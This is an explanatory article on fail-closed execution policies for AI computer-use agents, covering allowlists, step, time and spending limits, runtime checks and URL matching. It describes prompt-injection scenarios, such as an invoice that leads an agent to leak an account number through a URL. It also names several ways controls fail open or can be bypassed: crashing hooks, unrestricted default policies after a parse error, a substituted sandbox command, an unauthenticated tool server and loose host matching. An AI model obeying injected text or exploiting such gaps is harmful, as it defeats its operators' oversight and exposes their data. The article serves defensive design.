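# Fail-closed execution policies for AI agents: allowed sites and applications, limits on steps, time and spending, and refusal when the destination cannot be confirmed

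## What is a fail-closed execution policy?

An execution policy for an AI agent is a set of limits fixed before the agent starts a task. It specifies the websites and applications where the agent may act, and the most steps, time and money it may use. The policy fails closed if the agent must stop whenever the program that carries out its actions cannot confirm that the next action is permitted. Developers write such policies for agents that operate a browser or a whole desktop, because an agent with a mouse and keyboard can reach almost anything that a person at the same computer could.

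### The agent loop

The agent is a language model that works in rounds, called steps. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers who want the company's Claude models to operate a desktop, describes a typical arrangement. The model receives the task along with a screenshot or the text of a web page, and responds with a request for one or more actions, such as clicking a point, typing text or taking a new screenshot. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so an ordinary program called the runtime carries out the actions and returns the results. When one response requests several actions, they form a batch, which the runtime works through in order. A run is one attempt at one task, and it ends when the model responds without requesting any further action.

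Every action goes through the runtime, so the runtime can block any action. But the loop has no built-in limit and continues for as long as the model keeps generating action requests.

### An example, and why it needs limits

Take an invented company whose agent enters suppliers' invoices. The accounting site, invoices.example.com, shows each scanned invoice beside an empty form, and the agent copies the supplier, date and amounts into the form. Its policy fits in a short record:

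```
task:          enter today's invoices
websites:      invoices.example.com
applications:  Microsoft Edge
steps:         at most 40
time:          at most 10 minutes
model use:     at most 2 US dollars
purchases:     none
```

The most obvious reason for such a record is that agents make mistakes. This one might follow a link in a scanned invoice to the supplier's web shop and mistake the order form there for the one it has to fill in. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued guidance on AI agents that lists "emergent behaviors" among the new risks of agent autonomy (CISA, 2026). According to a passage that TinyFish quotes from the guidance, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

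An outsider can also cause the mistake on purpose. Prompt injection is text placed in a page or file to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. For example, a supplier, or someone posing as one, could add a line to an invoice telling the reader to "verify" the company's bank details on another site. A human clerk would probably dismiss it, but the model receives that line through the same channel as the rest of its work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. AWS's *Nova Act SDK security*, the guidance for Amazon's browser-agent toolkit, warns that trusted sites can also contain such text, because their forum comments, search results and attached documents may come from anyone. Both companies train their models to resist prompt injection, though AWS does not guarantee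 that the training will stop every attack. Both also advise developers to restrict the sites that the agent can reach.

That advice helps with only part of the problem, because a list of allowed sites limits where an agent acts but does much less to limit what it does there. With the record above in force, the runtime would refuse to open the false verification site, but it would not refuse an injected instruction to change the supplier's account number on invoices.example.com, where the agent is allowed to work.

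The limits on steps, time and money guard against a run that gets stuck, which can happen without an attacker and even when each action is harmless. For example, the form might reject a date and the agent might keep entering it in the same format. Suppose each step takes 15 seconds and costs 5 cents, the rate at which a run would reach all three limits at the same time. Without limits, and with nobody watching, a run that got stuck at 6 p.m. on Friday would reach 14,400 steps and $720 by 6 a.m. on Monday.

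### Refusing what is not listed, and refusing without an answer

The record is an allowlist. It names what the agent may use, and the runtime refuses everything else, including sites that nobody thought about. A blocklist names only what the agent may not use, so the runtime would permit those sites.

"Fail open" and "fail closed" describe what a runtime does when the check itself fails. Before each action, the runtime checks which site the agent is on. Sometimes it cannot find out, for example because the browser has frozen or a new window has no address yet. The destination is then unconfirmed, meaning the runtime cannot tell whether it is on the list of allowed sites. A runtime that fails open carries out the action anyway, while one that fails closed refuses.

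People often run the two ideas together, since both sound like "when in doubt, refuse". They are independent, and all four combinations exist:

| Policy | invoices.example.com | A site nobody listed | The runtime cannot read the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, fails open | permit | permit | permit |
| Blocklist, fails closed | permit | permit | refuse |
| Allowlist, fails open | permit | refuse | permit |
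| Allowlist, fails closed | permit | refuse | refuse |

The third row is the treacherous one, because it looks strict in every ordinary test. A programmer could produce it for the invoice agent with a few lines of reasonable-looking code:

```
def handle(action):
    try:
        host = current_host()
        if host not in allowed_hosts:
            return refuse(action)
    except TimeoutError:
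        log("could not read the address")
    return perform(action)
```

The host is the part of a web address that names the machine or service. If the agent goes to the supplier's shop, the function refuses the click because the host is not on the list. If Edge takes too long to report the current address, the function logs the problem and performs the click without checking the host. The function can keep the same list, but it should refuse clicks by default and allow one only after confirming that the host is on the list.

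The sample check that AWS gives to developers blocks an action if the host is missing or unlisted. It reads the host from the browser's address and blocks the action if it finds none. It then allows a host that is on the allowlist and not on the blocklist, and blocks every other host. If the check crashes before it returns a verdict, what happens to the action depends on the program that called it.

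Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how a check can fail open. Developers can attach small programs, called hooks, that inspect an action before it happens and can block it. As Anthropic described the mechanism in 2025, a hook blocks an action by ending with exit code 2, while any code other than 0 or 2 counts as a non-blocking error, which means the user sees the error message and execution continues. A Python program that crashes normally ends with code 1, so a hook with a correct allowlist would let every action through if a typo made it crash. Newer versions have a setting that makes a failed hook block the action, but most hooks still let it continue by default. A hook that ends normally without reporting a decision is less serious, because Anthropic says this doesn't count as approval and the action still goes through the usual permission rules.

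Older security practice also separates the two rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of safeguards for information systems includes SC-7(5), reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*. Under this safeguard, a system denies network traffic at its boundary by default and allows it by exception. Another safeguard, SC-7(18), covers failure of the firewall or other device that blocks the traffic. According to the explanation reproduced in Tenable's *Fail Secure*, such a failure must not let outside information into the device or release information without authority. NIST includes SC-7(5) in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, whereas Open Security Architecture marks SC-7(18) for high-impact systems only. An organisation with a moderate-impact system could therefore meet the baseline on both points with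 a strict allowlist and no provision for a broken firewall.

### Where the ideas come from

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published eight design principles for protecting information on computers with many users. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless specified conditions for allowing it are met. They credited the idea to E. L. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

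They gave two arguments for it. First, the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and refusing access to those objects is the safer default. Second, a faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, and someone whose work is blocked soon reports it. A mechanism that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the invoice company forgets to put a site on its allowlist, it finds out on the first morning, but it may not discover a gap in a blocklist until after the damage is done.

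The habit of merging the two ideas probably began with the 1975 principle, which covers unlisted objects and faulty mechanisms under one name. But Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only that a permission mechanism *tends* to fail by refusing. The function above has an allowlist and still fails open, because its last line performs the action unless something has already stopped it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that the principle applies to the underlying implementation as well as to the mechanism's outward appearance, and the function satisfies it only in outward appearance.

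Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, restated it as a check on "every requested action", which suits agents. Suppose the model returns a batch of three actions: click a link, type an amount, press Enter. The click may open a different site, and a runtime that checks the destination only at the start of the batch would not check where the amount is typed or Enter is pressed. Anthropic similarly advises developers who want a person to confirm important actions to ask before each action in the batch, because one batch can complete a whole multistep operation.

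The 1975 version covered startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A runtime that restarts after a crash and resumes the invoice run before it has loaded the policy would violate it. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since authority can change after the check. With a browser agent, the page can also change in that time.

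The idea of a single checkpoint is slightly older. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel, chaired by Glaser, that the US Air Force had asked how users with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program he liked. To guard against such a user, it proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, must always operate, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

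Anderson used the requirements to criticize Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when acting for a user, so the check did not always operate. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the check either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

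The same requirements help distinguish good agent designs from bad ones, since the agent's model can be treated much as the panel treated the malicious user's program. An instruction to the model such as "work only on invoices.example.com" fails the first requirement because a prompt injection may override it. A policy file that the agent can open and edit fails it too. A second language model that judges whether each page "looks like the accounting site" may catch some errors, but it would fail the third requirement because nobody can test it completely. A short comparison in ordinary code comes closer to meeting that requirement because it is small, but whether it always operates depends on whether it is placed in the runtime, the browser, the operating system or the network.

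Anderson's panel assumed that the system had positively identified every user. There is little doubt about the invoice agent's identity, but the system cannot assume that it has also identified what the agent is acting on. A reference monitor cannot check an unknown destination against its list.

### Failing closed is not always failing safe

The word "safe" in "fail-safe defaults" is ambiguous. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives two meanings of "fail-safe" and calls them "opposing design alternatives". In the first, which is synonymous with "fail-secure", a failing system stops in a way that preserves its security, though stopping may cause damage. In the second, it stops in a way that prevents damage to property, data or life, though stopping may breach security. Failing closed corresponds to the first meaning.

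An electric lock that stays shut in a power cut keeps thieves out but may trap people in a fire. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which avoids this conflict because outsiders cannot enter through it and people inside can leave in an emergency. The exit can protect both the shop and the people in it only because its designers knew which direction of movement was dangerous.

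For a software agent, it is less obvious which way of failing is dangerous. Suppose that invoices.example.com does not allow changes to a posted invoice, so the agent has to cancel the faulty one and enter a corrected copy. It cancels the invoice, Edge stops reporting the page's address, and the runtime refuses the next action. The policy has worked as written and no action has reached the wrong site, but the company's books now lack an invoice, and if nobody notices, the supplier goes unpaid. Permitting the action would have been a poor remedy, since the runtime could not confirm where the corrected invoice would go. It would have been safer for the agent to save the corrected copy as a draft before cancelling the original. The same refusal would then have left a spare draft and no gap in the books.

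Shirey also lists a middle course, fail-soft, in which a system shuts down only the affected, non-essential functions. The invoice runtime could refuse clicks and keystrokes but keep trying to read the address, which would give the run a chance to recover. This policy still fails closed for actions, and it has little downside if the time limit keeps running.

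## Where must the limits be enforced so that the agent cannot ignore them?

The invoice company can write its limits into the model's instructions, have the runtime check each action, set rules in the Edge browser, restrict which programs Windows will run, or filter the traffic that leaves the computer. Written instructions work only if the model follows them. The other controls can work whatever the model does, but each covers a different part of the agent's activity.

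### The prompt

The prompt is the text the model receives, including its instructions and the record of the run so far. It is the easiest place to put a limit, and it can hold rules that are hard to turn into code, such as "leave an invoice alone if it looks like a duplicate". An instruction to stay on invoices.example.com will probably prevent many accidental visits to other sites. But if the model still outputs a command to click on another site, nothing in the prompt can stop the click.

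In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) reviewed tools and agents for penetration testing, a simulated attack authorised by the system's owner. An agent that goes beyond the authorised system attacks somebody else's computer. The reviewers call an instruction such as "only test the authorised host" a request rather than a control, and they give three reasons why it can fail. Models choose their output partly at random, so an instruction that works in one run may fail in the next. A long run can push the instruction out of the context, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. A prompt injection can also override the instruction.

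### Losing a rule in a long run

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies how rules drop out of the context. The software around the model builds a new prompt for each step. When the run's history no longer fits, the software deletes old messages or replaces them with a summary, which may remove or weaken a rule they contained. For example, "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" might become "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original rule forbade.

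The study used recorded runs of two kinds of agent. It took 1,672 points at which a customer-service agent called its model, and 324 points at which a programming agent chose an action. The first agent ran on a toolkit called AutoGen and the second on one called OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro then replayed the histories at different levels of "pressure", the amount of ordinary material competing for space divided by the space available for it. At a pressure of 3, there is three times as much material as will fit. The rule sat either in protected system text, which the software does not shorten, or in an early message of the conversation. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule reached the model intact:

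| Place of the rule, and how the software shortens the history | Pressure 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected system text (both toolkits) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Early message; AutoGen keeps a limited number of messages | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Early message; AutoGen keeps a limited amount of text | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early message; AutoGen keeps the beginning and the end | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
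| Early message; OpenHands drops old messages | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early message; OpenHands writes a summary | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even protected text can be incomplete, because the rules may outgrow the space reserved for them. In a separate test with 48 cases, software that included as many of the applicable rules as would fit called the model with an incomplete set in 25 cases. When the software first checked whether the whole set would fit, it refused to call the model in those 25 cases. This check makes the prompt fail closed and takes very little work to build.

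The study does not establish how often rules get lost in practice. The recorded runs were far from overflowing, with a highest pressure of 0.044 for the customer-service agent and 0.113 for the programming agent, so Santos-Grueiro had to create the higher pressures artificially. In 90 further trials with five models, no model proposed a forbidden action, although the forbidden tool was always available and the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of the trials.

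That second result is only mildly reassuring, because the tools' descriptions still contained hints of the rule and 20 trials are few. If models proposed a forbidden action in 10% of such trials, about one in eight sets of 20 would still contain none. The invoice company should put its limits in the system text and have the runtime check that they fit, but a model that receives a rule intact can still break it.

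### Why a check outside the model is stronger

Noumi and colleagues give a short argument for putting the limit on destinations outside the model. Let *D* be the set of permitted destinations, and let *a* be an action that the model proposes. The check is a function *g*:

```
g(a) = 1  if target(a) is in D
g(a) = 0  otherwise
```

The runtime carries out *a* only if *g*(*a*) = 1, so it never carries out an action outside *D*. Even an attacker who fully controls the model's output can only propose actions.

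A prompt changes how likely the model is to propose an action outside *D*, but the runtime carries out whatever the model proposes. The chance of a violation is therefore at least the chance that the model proposes one. Noumi and colleagues add that the chance of a violation is at least the success rate of prompt injection, which is true when an injected instruction is present and directs the agent outside *D*.

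Suppose that the invoice agent, restrained only by a prompt, obeys one in 100 injected instructions to visit another site. If it processes 100 invoices that each contain such an instruction, the chance that it obeys at least once is 63%. Better training that cuts the rate to one in 1,000 would reduce this chance to about 10%. With a working check in the runtime, the chance of an action on the other site is zero at either rate.

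The zero follows from the definitions, and Noumi and colleagues acknowledge that their quantitative claims are analytic. The zero depends on two premises, and a real system can violate either.

One premise is that every action passes through the check. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes a demonstration he built in which three agents shared a server with eight tools. Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product he used to build the agents, limited each one to its own selection of tools, so the finance agent could not look up inventory whatever its model decided. But Gomez found that the server itself had no authentication, so a program that called it directly would bypass the limits. The invoice company could make a similar mistake if it gave its agent a terminal as well as a browser, and the runtime checked clicks but not terminal commands. One command could then send the day's invoices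 anywhere.

The other premise is that the check is correct, and in particular that target(*a*) is the place the action will affect. This is easier to ensure in penetration testing, where a request to a scanning tool names the machine to scan. Even there, the procedure of Noumi and colleagues rejects requests whose other arguments contain a second target. A browser agent's request, such as "click at 412, 300", names no site, so the runtime has to work out the destination from the state of the browser.

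Noumi and colleagues require *g* to be total, meaning that it returns an answer for every possible action, even when it can't confirm the destination. In that case, an answer of 1 could let through an action outside *D*, so *g* must fail closed by returning 0 to keep the chance of a violation at zero.

### The runtime check in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio's computer use feature lets an agent operate a Windows computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard. By default, the agent can work on any website and in any application. To restrict it, a developer has to switch on "access control" and list the permitted websites and applications. Microsoft suggests computer use for invoice processing, among other tasks, so a company could build something close to the invoice agent without ever limiting where it acts.

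Once switched on, access control blocks the agent from acting on unlisted sites, but not from opening them. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and Microsoft Edge. The agent can still type into Edge's search bar and open Bing, but any attempt to interact with Bing then fails. This is consistent with a check based on where the agent is when it acts, not where the action leads, since the agent is still in a permitted application while it types in the search bar.

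For some mistakes that is enough. If the invoice agent wanders into the supplier's shop, it can look at the order form but cannot fill it in. An attacker may need only the page to open, though. Suppose an injected line tells the agent to open this address, with the supplier's real account number at the end:

```
https://verify.example.net/check?account=12345678
```

Opening the page delivers the account number to whoever runs verify.example.net, even if the agent clicks nothing. The page can also contain more injected instructions, which reach the model in the next screenshot.

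Microsoft wrote this description of access control for the preview version. *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026) announced the full release on May 13. Nine days later, a vendor's blog (Digital Applied, 2026) still quoted Microsoft's sentence about opening unlisted sites as a current limitation. This is weak evidence about the released product, and Microsoft may change the behaviour at any time. A company can test its own version by telling an agent to open an unlisted page on a server the company controls, then checking whether the server received the request.

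### The browser, the operating system and the network

Microsoft also advises customers to restrict the machine itself, which fills gaps that access control leaves open. Customers can limit web access to trusted sites with Edge policy settings, which an administrator can distribute through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing computers. They can also limit which programs run with a Windows feature called Application Control. Microsoft's slide deck *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* likewise lists the Intune controls separately from the agent's own allowlist.

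An Edge policy applies before the browser loads a page, whether the agent typed the address, clicked a link or followed a redirect. It could therefore stop Bing or the false verification site from opening. But it does not affect other browsers or desktop programs, and it does not distinguish harmless from harmful actions on a permitted page.

Application Control restricts which programs can run. If the invoice machine can run only Edge and the runtime, the agent cannot get around the Edge policy by starting a second browser. Application Control cannot restrict websites, because Edge is the same program whether it displays the accounting site or the supplier's shop. Microsoft also recommends a Windows account with only the permissions that the task needs. This protects the other controls, which an agent with administrator rights might be able to change.

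A firewall or filtering proxy on the network covers traffic from every program on the machine. It would stop the account number from reaching verify.example.net even if the runtime and Edge had let the request through. However, web traffic is usually encrypted, so the filter can generally identify the host but cannot read the page or the form. It also cannot control work in a desktop application that sends nothing over the network.

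The network list usually has to be longer than the agent's own list, because other programs need connections too. If the invoice runtime is on the same machine as Edge, the firewall has to let the runtime reach the company that hosts the model. *Remote execution environment sandbox*, from the software development platform GitLab, describes a list of this kind. GitLab always permits its programming agents to reach the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agents. Customers can add a recommended set of more than a hundred domains, which includes GitHub's text-sharing service and Amazon's file storage. An attacker could have an account on either, and GitLab warns that someone could use the recommended domains to take data out. A narrower list in the browser or runtime is therefore still useful behind such a firewall.

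The company can set these limits only on a machine it manages. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* describes a hosted browser that needs no setup, but a customer's Intune policies do not apply to it, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production. Customers can instead enrol Microsoft's pools of cloud PCs in Intune or use their own Windows machines.

The following table compares the controls on four events in an invoice run, assuming that each control works properly and has a suitable list. It leaves out the prompt, which might prevent any of these events but is not guaranteed to.

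| Event | Runtime check | Edge policy | Application Control | Network filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent clicks a link to the supplier's shop | Stops the click if the check covers where links lead; otherwise stops actions in the shop | Stops the page from loading | No effect | Stops the connection |
| The agent tries to use a second browser | Stops actions in it | No effect | Stops it from starting | Limits the sites it can reach |
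| An unlisted program uploads invoices to an unlisted site | No effect if the program runs without the runtime | No effect | Stops the program from starting | Stops the upload |
| The agent changes a supplier's account number on invoices.example.com | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row needs a control at the destination. The company could give the agent its own account on the accounting site, with permission to enter invoices but not to edit suppliers' details. That restriction would hold even if every check on the agent's side failed. Gomez had looked for the same kind of control on his server.

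Unlike sites and applications, steps exist only in the agent loop, so the runtime has to count them. The browser and the firewall cannot detect where one step ends and the next begins. As a backup for the time limit, the operating system can end a runtime that has frozen.

Microsoft's security strategy combines several of these controls. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) describes it as surrounding models, whose behaviour varies, with deterministic controls on identity, machines, networks and other parts of the system. Combining controls helps because they have different gaps, but it helps less if one fault can disable several of them together.

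### When the check is missing or broken

If the runtime crashes, the agent stops, because the model has no other connection to the computer. But if a separate check crashes, the runtime may well be able to continue without it, so someone has to decide in advance whether it should.

GitLab runs its programming agents in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts the files and websites available to a program. To prevent tampering, the agent cannot write to the directory that holds the sandbox's settings. But if the sandbox software is missing, or the machine lacks the privileges to create the enclosure, GitLab by default runs the agent without it and puts a warning in the job's log. GitLab says it does this to keep the work going. Without the sandbox, the customer's network rules, including any allowlist, no longer apply, and the agent can reach any destination that the machine can reach.

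Administrators can instead require the sandbox, so that a job fails with an error if the sandbox is unavailable. A project cannot switch this requirement off in its settings file, but it may be able to defeat it by replacing `srt`, the command that creates the sandbox. The requirement is checked by looking for a command with that name, and a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program has it. GitLab therefore says that the requirement cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting network traffic by external means, such as a firewall on the host. That firewall would also limit a job with a substitute `srt`, provided the project cannot change the firewall's rules.

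Tirith, a tool that checks terminal commands, has a `fail_mode` setting that can be "open" or "closed". In version 0.3.0, tirith_core's *policy.rs*, which loads Tirith's policies, sets it to "open" by default. A company can change the setting in its policy file. But if Tirith cannot read or interpret that file, it prints a warning and loads the default policy, in which `fail_mode` is "open" and the company's own blocklist is empty.

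Suppose the company's file contains these lines, and someone makes a formatting error further down:

```
fail_mode: closed
allow_bypass_env: false
policy_server_url: https://policy.example.com
policy_fetch_fail_mode: closed
```

Tirith discards the whole file, including the company's instructions for handling a failure. It returns to failing open and again lets a person at the terminal bypass it by setting an environment variable. It also loses the address of the central policy server. Unless the company has supplied that address separately, Tirith never contacts the server, so the instruction to fail closed when the server is unavailable has no effect either. Tirith's built-in rules may still catch some dangerous commands.

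The same code handles other failures more strictly. If the policy server rejects Tirith's credentials, tirith_core switches to a fail-closed policy regardless of the settings. It ignores a trusted-site entry with an unreadable expiry date, and by default it blocks a command if a request for human approval times out. Because the developers evidently thought about these failures, the handling of a damaged policy file is easy to overlook.

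The invoice function that performed a click after failing to read the address had a similar flaw: it caught an exception, the signal that something has gone wrong, and continued. When the flaw is in the code that loads the policy, it affects every later action:

```
def load_policy(path):
    try:
        return parse(read(path))
    except Exception:
        log("could not load the policy")
        return Policy()      # default: no restrictions
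```

The replacement policy permits everything. Every later check succeeds, and the log contains a single warning followed by many normal approvals. This is harder to notice than a check that fails on each action. Removing the `try` block would be safer, as long as the runtime cannot start a run without a policy. Another option is to return a policy that refuses every action.

An empty allowlist can serve as that policy only if the rest of the program takes it to mean "nothing is permitted". Some programmers use an empty list to mean "no restrictions", and a missing list then leaves the agent unrestricted. The invoice runtime should refuse to act whenever the list is missing, unreadable or empty.

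The company can also set up the system so that the agent cannot act unless the check is running. If the invoice machine's only route to the internet goes through the filtering proxy, a proxy crash cuts the connection. If Edge is only configured to use the proxy and the network also permits direct connections, losing that setting leaves the agent online without a filter. Before relying on either arrangement, the company can use a test copy of the accounting site to damage the policy file, stop the proxy, and end the checking program during a run, confirming each time that the agent can no longer enter an invoice.

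## How are allowed websites specified and matched?

The invoice agent's record allows one website, invoices.example.com. A program has to decide whether each address belongs to that site, but the entry doesn't cover every case. For example, the accounting software may have a test version at test.invoices.example.com, or its pages may contain a document viewer that another company runs. Products for running agents treat these cases differently, so the same entry can permit more in one product than in another.

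### The parts of a web address

Suppose the agent opens this address to enter an invoice:

```
https://invoices.example.com:443/new?supplier=17
```

The scheme, `https`, is the protocol the browser uses. With `https`, the browser encrypts the connection and checks a certificate that identifies the host, neither of which it does with `http`. The host is `invoices.example.com`, and the port, 443, is a number that selects one service on that host. Browsers assume port 443 for `https` and port 80 for `http`, so most addresses leave the port out. The path, `/new`, selects a page, and the query after the question mark passes extra data to the server.

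Host names are most general at the right-hand end. Whoever registered `example.com` controls its subdomains, which are all the names that end in `.example.com`. The owner of any domain can put any words at the left-hand end, so those words are not evidence of who owns the name.

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read a page from another unless the other site permits it. The origin is therefore a natural unit for an allowlist. A path is a weaker boundary, because browsers do not isolate pages of the same origin from each other.

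### Checking an address

The runtime can check an address in five steps:

1. Parse it, which means splitting it into its parts, with a standard parser.
2. Normalise the parts, by putting the scheme and host in lower case and filling in a missing port.
3. Refuse the address if it does not parse or has no host.
4. Compare the whole host with the hosts on the list.
5. Compare the scheme and port with those listed for that host.

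In Python, the check takes a few lines:

```
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

ALLOWED = {"invoices.example.com": ("https", 443)}
DEFAULT_PORT = {"https": 443, "http": 80}

def permitted(address):
    try:
        parts = urlsplit(address)
        host, port = parts.hostname, parts.port
    except ValueError:
        return False               # does not parse
    if port is None:
        port = DEFAULT_PORT.get(parts.scheme)
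    if host not in ALLOWED:
        return False               # unlisted, or no host
    return (parts.scheme, port) == ALLOWED[host]
```

Python's parser already converts the scheme and host to lower case. The function gives these verdicts on eight addresses:

| Address | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://invoices.example.com/new` | Permit | Scheme, host and port all match |
| `HTTPS://Invoices.Example.com:443/new` | Permit | The same origin, written differently |
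| `http://invoices.example.com/new` | Refuse | Unencrypted |
| `https://invoices.example.com:8443/new` | Refuse | Different port, so possibly a different program |
| `https://test.invoices.example.com/new` | Refuse | Subdomain |
| `https://myinvoices.example.com/new` | Refuse | Another host whose name ends in the same letters |
| `https://invoices.example.com.example.net/new` | Refuse | Belongs to the owner of example.net |
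| `https://invoices.example.com:99999/new` | Refuse | No such port exists, so the address does not parse |

Checking only how an address begins or how its host ends can let in the wrong sites. Testing whether the host ends in `invoices.example.com` would let in myinvoices.example.com. Testing whether the address begins with `https://invoices.example.com` would let in the page on example.net, which an attacker could own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Browser Use, a toolkit for browser agents. The toolkit's check of allowed domains misidentified which part of an address was the host until version 0.1.45 corrected it.

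Even a standard parser leaves some risk, because the browser may use a different one from the runtime. Browsers repair many malformed addresses that other parsers reject or split differently, so the runtime could approve one host and the browser open another. The runtime can avoid this by rebuilding the address from the parts it has checked and giving the browser only the rebuilt version. It should also check the address the browser reports after loading the page.

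### One entry, several meanings

A company may also want to allow a site's subdomains. The safe test accepts a host only if it equals the list entry or ends in a dot followed by the entry. If the entry is `example.com`, this test allows `app.example.com` but blocks `notexample.com`, which anybody could have registered. Google Cloud's *UrlList syntax reference*, which covers Google's filtering proxy, has an equivalent rule that a partial domain matches only complete subdomain names.

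Products differ on whether a plain entry covers subdomains. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a filter for links in a workplace assistant's answers, where an entry for `glean.com` also covers `app.glean.com`. Subdomains also match without a wildcard in the lists that govern Copilot in Edge, according to Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs*.

In AWS's sample code for Nova Act, a plain entry covers one host. The code compares hosts using `fnmatch`, a Python function designed for file names, in which `*` stands for any characters. The entry `*.example.com` therefore covers subdomains at any depth but not example.com itself. Without the dot, `*example.com` also covers notexample.com. The sample ignores the scheme and port, so if invoices.example.com is on the list, it would permit both the unencrypted address and the one with port 8443 in the table above.

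OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the most explicit rules, which apply to the version of its Codex programming agent that runs on a developer's own machine. The entry `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches only its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both. Microsoft's rules for Copilot Studio are less clear. An entry such as `example.com` includes "all pages on that website", and developers can use `*` for subdomains. Microsoft's examples list `contoso.com` and `*.contoso.com` separately, which suggests that the plain entry covers one host, but they don't show whether the wildcard also covers `contoso.com`.

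| Product | Does `example.com` cover app.example.com? | Does `*.example.com` cover example.com? |
|---|---|---|
| Glean | Yes | Not specified |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes | Not specified |
| Nova Act sample code | No | No |
| Codex on a local machine | No | No |
| Copilot Studio | Apparently not | Not specified |

The mistake is more dangerous in a blocklist than in an allowlist. If `*.example.com` on an allowlist fails to cover example.com, the agent cannot open the site and somebody notices. AWS's sample also has a blocklist with the entry `*.blocked-domain.com`, which does not cover blocked-domain.com itself. The sample still refuses that site because it is not on the allowlist, but if a developer replaced the allowlist with `*`, the agent could open it.

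Subdomains of the same domain can also belong to unrelated people. Microsoft's sample invoice task for Copilot Studio uses pages on computerusedemos.blob.core.windows.net. The first part of that name identifies one customer's account with Microsoft's file storage service, and any other customer can create an account under the same domain. A developer who shortened the entry to `*.blob.core.windows.net` would allow all of these accounts, including any created by an attacker.

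Paths cause a similar problem. Microsoft's sample entries for Edge's general list of allowed sites include `hosting.com/good_path`, which allows only part of a site, and `.exact.hostname.com`, where the initial dot excludes subdomains. For browsing with Copilot, however, Edge compares only the origin and ignores any path. An administrator who copied the first entry into the Copilot allowlist would therefore allow all of hosting.com.

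Products also treat an empty list differently. If a Codex user turns on the local network proxy without listing any domains, Codex blocks all external destinations. Microsoft effectively disables browsing with Copilot in Edge until an administrator lists a domain. By contrast, mercurialsolo's *URL allowlist*, from a small project for running browser agents, applies no restriction when the list is empty or missing.

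The default settings for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages, depend on the customer. The extension is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, even after the extension is turned on, Claude cannot open a site until an owner of the organisation's account allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

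According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, the lists govern both where Claude can navigate and where it can act. Copilot Studio's list, in the preview version, restricted only actions. Anthropic's lists also apply to the browser built into its desktop app. If a person types a blocked address there, the page still loads for the person, but the app disables Claude's tools on it.

### Redirects, frames, pop-ups and background requests

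Correct matching helps only with the addresses that the runtime checks. Web pages involve many others, and the policy has to cover those too.

A redirect is a server's instruction to the browser to go to a different address. Many reputable sites use redirects, for instance to count clicks on outgoing links, so an address on a permitted host can lead to an unlisted host. The browser should check each address in a chain of redirects before requesting it. If the runtime checks only the final page, every site along the way has already received a request.

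Signing in also often involves redirects. Suppose invoices.example.com sends the browser to login.example.com and back. If only the first host is on the list, the run fails before the agent can sign in. Adding the second host would fix that, but might also let the agent change the account's password. The policy could instead let the browser pass through the sign-in site, block the agent from acting there, and have the runtime enter the password.

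Copilot Studio can store passwords for named websites and enter them when a sign-in prompt appears. Developers specify these sites in the same format as the allowlist, including wildcards, so a carelessly chosen wildcard could affect which sites receive a password as well as where the agent works.

A frame is an area of a page that displays another page, often from a different origin. AWS's sample checks the address in the browser's address bar, which shows only the outer page's address. If the accounting site displayed an advertisement in a frame, the sample would permit a click on it.

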